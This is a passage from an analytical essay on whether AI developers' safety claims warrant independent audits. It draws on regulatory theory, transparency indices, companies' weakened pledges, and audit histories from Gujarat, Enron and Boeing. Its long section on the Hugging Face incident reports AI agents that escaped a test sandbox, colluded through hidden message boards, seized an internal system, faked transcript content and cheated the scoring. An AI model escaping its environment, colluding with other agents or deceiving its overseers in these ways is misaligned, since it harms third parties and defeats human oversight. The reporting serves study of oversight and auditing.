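So far the argument has compared flawed markets with a government that measures harm correctly and acts on it. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, attacked that comparison. He argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ..." The state can force people to do things, which no company can, so companies try to get the state to use that power in their favor.

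According to Stigler, industries want four things from the state: direct subsidies, control over entry by new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. An industry with influence often prefers control of entry to cash, because cash would attract new firms that take a share of it. He reports that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers kept falling even as the freight they carried grew enormously. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with trains by serving two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

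Such rules survive because the winners care much more than the losers. An oil company will pay lobbyists to keep a quota worth millions to it, while a driver who pays slightly more for petrol has little reason even to learn that the quota exists. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that large developers would come to like audits that a small competitor couldn't afford. Critics already accuse them of wanting such audits. A delay costing $50 million might only inconvenience Google but bankrupt a start-up. Evaluators are an interest group too, since compulsory audits would guarantee them customers.

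Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, admire Stigler's theory but think he overstated it. Industry fought many of the environmental and consumer rules of his time and lost. Within a decade or so of his article, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if those industries controlled their regulators. Stigler's statistics can also be explained without industry influence. He found that states with long rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways less, allowed heavier trucks. But those states may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Carrigan and Coglianese add that a rule can serve an industry and the public at once. An audit requirement could therefore please the largest AI companies and still be worth having.

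The economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, later offered a less absolute version of it, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that safety rules can do good on balance but points out that they often hurt competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and many small American banks closed under the burden of the 2010 financial reforms. Peltzman's version seems a better guide to AI than Stigler's original claim because it treats the loss of competition as one drawback to weigh rather than as proof of a rule's real purpose.

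Officials also make honest mistakes. They may require a useless test, hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one. They can be slow, and Stigler cites a finding that federal review made natural gas sold across state lines 5% to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. A rule can also distort the work it measures. Dranove and Jin report that public report cards may have led some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and that firms may neglect other aspects of quality when a rule covers only one. AI companies that must pass a fixed set of biological tests might put less effort into risks that no one has written a test for.

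### A decision rule

An outside check is worth its cost when

*q* × *e* × *H* > *K*.

| Quantity | Meaning | Evidence that would help to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | The chance that a company's safety claim is wrong in a way that would lead to serious harm | Comparisons of past safety reports with what came out later |
| *e* | The chance that the check finds the error and someone acts on it in time, when the company alone would not have | Experiments with auditors, and records of what evaluators found or missed with different access |
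| *H* | The size of the harm, including harm to people who never used the product | Past incidents and tests of what models can do |
| *K* | Everything the check costs: fees, delay, lost benefits to users, leaks, false alarms, weaker competition and misplaced confidence | The length and price of past evaluations, and the effects of similar rules in other industries |

A claim can be false without anyone getting hurt, so *q* is smaller than the chance that the claim is false. *e* measures only what the check adds. An evaluator who confirms what the company's staff already knew may give readers more confidence, but prevents no harm unless someone acts differently as a result.

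Even if a check passes this test, a government should not require it if the company would arrange it anyway. It should require a check only when the check would cost the company more than the company would gain from it, as in the first example, and when stronger liability would not fix that more cheaply. Public money needs a separate reason, such as that many organisations would use the result but none would pay for it alone. The benefit must then exceed the spending plus the likely cost of officials' mistakes.

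Nobody can measure *q* exactly for a new model, but the rule still helps because it shows how good a check would have to be. In the first example, if *q* is 2% and *H* is $20 billion, a check that costs society $350 million is worthwhile only if *e* is above 87.5%. An evaluator with four days and no access to the company's records would find that hard to achieve. If the cost falls to $175 million, an *e* of 44% is enough.

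## How companies' safety reports compare with what came out later

The decision rule requires an estimate of *q*, the chance that a company's safety claim is dangerously wrong. The natural way to estimate it is to compare old safety reports with what people learned later. Companies rarely publish the facts needed for this comparison, so the best-known outside reviews grade companies on what they do publish.

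### Grading the documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute published the averages but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

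Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI (the developer of Grok), DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its seven experts runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Most of the others are academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. A strict panel would tend to mark every company down, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

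*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta dropped 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

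The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators that year and made several of them harder to meet. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74%, but the list of companies had changed too. Nine companies were scored in both years. All of them took part in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025.

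Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. This fits poorly with the theory that companies will disclose everything because customers treat silence as bad news. If customers did, a company in the middle would have a strong reason to disclose more.

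Neither index can show whether the documents are true. A developer can earn credit for publishing a test it ran badly, and a company that puts more effort into its submission scores higher. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, the problem OpenAI raised about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

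In its index, the Future of Life Institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. About a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, a team inside OpenAI had seen one of the company's models get onto the internet without permission, but the institute's panel had no way to know this. The panel's grade may have been a fair reading of OpenAI's documents, but five weeks later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

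Published test results can also mislead by being incomplete. A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to see the worst it could do, or afterwards, to see whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of the two. Anthropic published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but none with the safeguards on. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1.

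Bowen and colleagues gave four models a set of chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did about equally well on the original questions, answering 70% to 75% correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Readers need both results, because the knowledge scores alone make the two models look equally risky, and the refusals alone don't show how much harm o1 could do if someone got past its safeguards. All these models are now obsolete, and practice has improved in places. For example, SecureBio was able to test Astra without its usual biological refusals.

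### Promises and conduct

Promises are easier to check than test results, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

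Anthropic kept some of these promises, though doing so was expensive. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections, meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy forced it to develop the filters these protections required.

On 24 February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes several other changes. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, but no longer commits to this itself. It also no longer promises to make a full case that the risks are acceptable once a model can do the work of a junior researcher. It kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every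 three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some unreleased ones. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking a commitment.

Anthropic said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also said the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Every developer whose own test results can delay its product has the same incentive to avoid such a declaration.

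People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise. A footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. One reading is that this made the promise conditional from the start, though Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe it was unconditional. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on competitors' actions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regard the commitments as broken and that some now give no weight to such promises from AI companies.

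Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable because they prefer an honest policy to a stricter one that the company would not follow. Their comparison of the two policies seems right, but outsiders valued the promise because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before that point. The replacement still depends mostly on self-reports. Anthropic sets its goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the company must get an outside review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions, which it said its models had not yet met. The policy also keeps changing, and by July Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

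The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. Google DeepMind, however, extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use.

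Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also used to ban military uses of their models and have gradually reversed those bans. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it. He still maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits, because a person had made the final decision. He may have been right, but Anthropic could not observe how the military had used Claude.

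In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left, and that one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts Fortune's report that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI closed another safety team, led by Brundage, in October 2024 and a third in February 2026. Brundage is now lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so one of the main advocates of outside audits is also a former employee with a view of how OpenAI treats its safety staff.

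OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it did so because the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. These decisions lost OpenAI money or time, so they are better evidence of its intentions than the text of its framework.

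### The departure of David Robinson

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned days after that cancellation. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed." He objected in particular to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

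According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It added that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The cancelled release supports OpenAI's claim that it holds models back when needed, but the Hugging Face incident is hard to reconcile with its claim that it keeps their capabilities within what it can safely manage.

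As reported, Robinson criticized OpenAI for a lack of care, not for dishonesty, and he did not accuse it of putting false results in its system cards. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that the cards are untrue, but stronger evidence that an accurate card can describe inadequate work, because few people knew better what went into them. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he said the team was so busy testing and launching models that it had little time for anything larger. He concluded that pressure for safety would have to come partly from outside.

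People who resign in public are not typical employees, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four other people with senior safety, alignment or ethics roles who had left by mid-August. Such departures can have many causes. OpenAI's remaining safety staff may disagree with Robinson, but they have much more to lose than he does by speaking publicly.

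### Two reports on one break-in

The Hugging Face incident allows an unusually direct comparison, because OpenAI and a team of outsiders both published reports on it on 26 August 2026. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on AI agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its software.

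OpenAI's 38-page technical report covers the break-in and the events before and after it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is 91 pages long but has a much narrower subject.

| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to July, plus plans for the future | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Who set the terms | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information; both sides agreed on seven questions |
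| Access | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers |
| Main additions | Early warnings, staff decisions, damage to Hugging Face and planned fixes | Number of agents, how they cooperated, their reasoning and the weaknesses of the evidence |

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's management come from OpenAI. By its account, agents in training began leaving each other unauthorised messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent leaving such messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible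 for incident response had not understood how much the communication between agents mattered.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI linked the intrusion to what it had noticed on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and told the public the next day. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. An outside evaluator with access to internal alerts would have had about six weeks between late May and the attack to ask questions. But OpenAI's staff saw the same signs and let the work continue, so an outside evaluator might have done the same.

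OpenAI invited outside scrutiny while its own investigation was still running. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began work on its premises on 29 July. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in all. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 for the third visit, including some they already had. The extra time led them to expand and revise their report considerably. For example, until the last visit they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, when it was an agent's name. If the researchers had stopped after two days as planned, their report would have been less accurate, and readers would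 not have been able to tell.

The restrictions were also substantial. METR gives the official scope as 26 June to 13 July, but its team saw only one transcript from before 6 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by the Redwood researcher on the team, describes the week from 7 July as the period OpenAI had defined. In practice, the outsiders could not examine the warning signs in May, the decision to let the test continue in June, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's investigation, its safeguards, its planned fixes and the question of how training had produced such behaviour.

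OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame onto the test. METR found that the design had contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

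OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the arrangement, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report points out. METR took no fee, as usual, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

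Apart from the limits set by OpenAI's terms, the investigation was weakened by its reliance on an AI model. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view as it read, and could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had also faked small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found no sign of larger forgeries, but they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident.

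Even with these limits, the outside report changed public understanding of the incident. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. METR found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It discusses cheating elsewhere, but METR's account makes clear that large groups of agents were working together to fool the scoring system. This matters for preventing a repeat, because a stronger barrier around the test would not by itself make the agents less willing to cheat.

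The reports agree in places. OpenAI researchers told METR that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which matches OpenAI's timeline. They seem to conflict on a smaller point. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face logins on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the difference.

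Several of OpenAI's claims remain unchecked. OpenAI wrote in a heading of its report that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", which can only describe what it intended. It also says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. METR thought that one type of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not have permission to investigate. OpenAI engaged an outside security firm, CrowdStrike, to help validate its main findings, but as an adviser rather than an independent reviewer.

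OpenAI revised its public account before August, adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not evidence of bad reporting as long as the company dates and explains them. That standard is sensible because early reports of any complicated incident are likely to contain errors, which also means that a company's first statement deserves less confidence than its later ones.

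METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory for serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR could do neither in July's case, as OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

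### Why known failures are a poor sample

Cases like this one are a poor basis for calculating *q*. The Hugging Face break-in became known partly because its victim noticed it. The public learned of the warning signs from May and June only after the break-in, and nobody can know whether OpenAI would have disclosed them otherwise. Journalists also have little reason to write about safety claims that turn out to be correct.

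This can greatly distort the record. In a hypothetical case, developers make 1,000 safety claims, of which 50 are false. Half of the false claims are exposed when something goes wrong, while outsiders confirm only 2% of the true ones. The public then knows of 25 false claims and 19 true ones, and could easily conclude that more than half of all safety claims are false, when the real figure is 5%.

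The error can also make companies look more reliable than they are. If developers monitored their models so badly that none of the 50 false claims came out, the public would know about only the 19 true ones. The companies would look perfectly reliable even though they had been wrong just as often.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will have a longer list of known failures than one that does neither. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. Google's Gemini compromised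 three companies in the spring of 2026, according to Playtech's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. xAI has a short public record of safety problems, but this may be due more to how little it discloses than to how safe its models are.

An evaluator could get a better estimate by starting with the claims rather than the failures, picking 50 statements at random from a year's system cards before anyone knew which were wrong. The evaluator would then check each one against the company's test logs, incident records and staff accounts. Some would be impossible to settle, such as a prediction that safeguards will withstand attacks that nobody has tried. But the evaluator would learn how often ordinary claims are true, including those that never led to a break-in, and could repeat the check at every developer on the same terms.

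## What experiments and failures in other industries show about auditors

Spot checks on a random sample of safety claims would be useful only if the checkers reported what they found. Checkers in other industries often haven't, and a common reason is that the company they were checking chose and paid them. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is normal in accounting and in many kinds of environmental and product testing. The best evidence on how it affects audits, and on whether a different arrangement works better, comes from a trial in western India.

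### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Auditors visited each factory in three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

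This system had many formal safeguards. The regulator licensed auditors and recertified their teams every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. A factory that filed no report risked closure. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

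The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

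The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of those factories, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

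The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Auditors reported airborne particle levels between three-quarters of the limit and the limit at 73% of factories, but the engineers found levels in that range at only 19%. The auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

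These figures give a rough value for *d*, the share of false claims that a checker catches. If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, they caught about 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one. A report that a pollutant was within its limit would then have been right about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come just from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, whose auditors put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

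Pollution was also lower at the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank by nearly half, although they argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations. Only water pollution clearly improved, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

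The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the factory with closure or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at factories that could expect the regulator to act on the results.

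Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive." They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the engineers started colluding with the auditors.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution jumped as soon as accuracy pay began, after falling for most of the previous year. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old system. The researchers believe that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could collect higher pay without doing better work. Without assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient,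 and if the fee were too low, an assigned auditor could not afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, and if it is right, a government that copies only the cheapest change should not expect an 80% improvement.

Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and factories there now pay a fixed fee. India's national rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). The national rules bar auditors from projects where they have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national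 scheme also needs pooled fees so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had a very large client in the energy company Enron, whereas Gujarat's auditors had many small ones. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fees if it upset Enron, and it was also auditing work it had helped design. It ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

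Andersen's other clients then abandoned it, so it did eventually suffer for its failure. In theory, the fear of such a loss should have kept it honest. That fear may be weaker now. The policy analyst Keller Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He adds that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

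Competition made credit rating agencies more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to grade them, with AAA meaning the least risk. Scholl writes that if an agency's analyst thought a package did not deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for lenient ones came years later and never threatened their survival.

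There is also statistical evidence that commercial pressure affected ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on packages of debt rated by a single agency. The agency's internal monitoring team judged the packages more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

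The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. The employees who did this were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

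The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, puts the death toll at 346. It blames Boeing's engineering and management as well as regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the firm it was meant to oversee.

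The House Transportation Committee (2020) accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, was later more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing aircraft. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

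Independent inspectors might have resisted the pressure on Boeing's employees, but they would still have needed the missing information and the skill to understand it. They might also have had to talk to engineers, since whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had not listened to its own specialists. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protections.

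Boeing's case shows the risk of checking a company only against existing rules. An AI developer could pass an audit against its own safety framework even if the framework doesn't cover the main danger its model poses. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks only three kinds of dangerous capability.

All three cases became famous because they ended in disaster, so they are not evidence of how often auditors fail. They show that auditors can fail for different reasons, and that a remedy for one failure may not prevent another. Separating auditing from consulting would have removed one of Andersen's conflicts of interest, but banks could still have shopped for ratings. Assigning rating agencies at random would have stopped that, but it would not have helped the FAA understand Boeing's software.

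### Boilers, electrical goods and accounting firms

Some private inspectors have earned lasting trust. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. Koivula and Tlaie recount that more than 20 business owners then set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name now shared by German bodies that inspect products such as cars and medical devices.

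Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, a careless inspection could cost it money. The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had the same incentive to be careful. Brundage and colleagues, one of whom works for UL Solutions, report that the UL mark now goes on 22 billion products a year. UL charges for its tests, so a check can be sound even when the company being tested pays for it. It probably helps that UL has so many customers that losing one would do it little harm, and that its test standards took decades to develop.

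These successes are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. Boilers and electrical goods might have become safer without inspection as engineers learned to build them better, and a safety mark can be popular even if the tests behind it don't prevent accidents. Voluntary testing also had legal backing. Brundage and colleagues note that legal requirements have often been needed to get every manufacturer to take part in product testing.

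European product rules combine self-reports with outside checks. For most products, manufacturers can declare safety themselves, but they must test against shared standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility if the declaration is wrong. Officials spot-check products on the market and can order recalls. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and run tests. This system is closer to what AI companies do now than a full audit would be, but AI has few shared standards that a declaration could cite.

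After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The law also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, which dealt with part of Andersen's conflict of interest. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US markets regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that the proposal failed.

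According to Brundage and colleagues, the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised audit firms for lax attention to detail and for ticking boxes. This could mean that inspection has done little to improve audits, or that inspectors now find poor work that nobody noticed before. To tell which is true, researchers would need to compare similar audits with and without the threat of inspection, rather than just count defects. The engineers' repeat visits in Gujarat provided such a comparison.

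Better inspection would not prevent every kind of failure either. Brundage and colleagues observe that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that the public expects more of them than auditors promise. People could likewise take a favourable AI audit to mean that a model is safe, when the auditor only confirmed that the company followed its procedures.

### Whether competing AI auditors would be lenient

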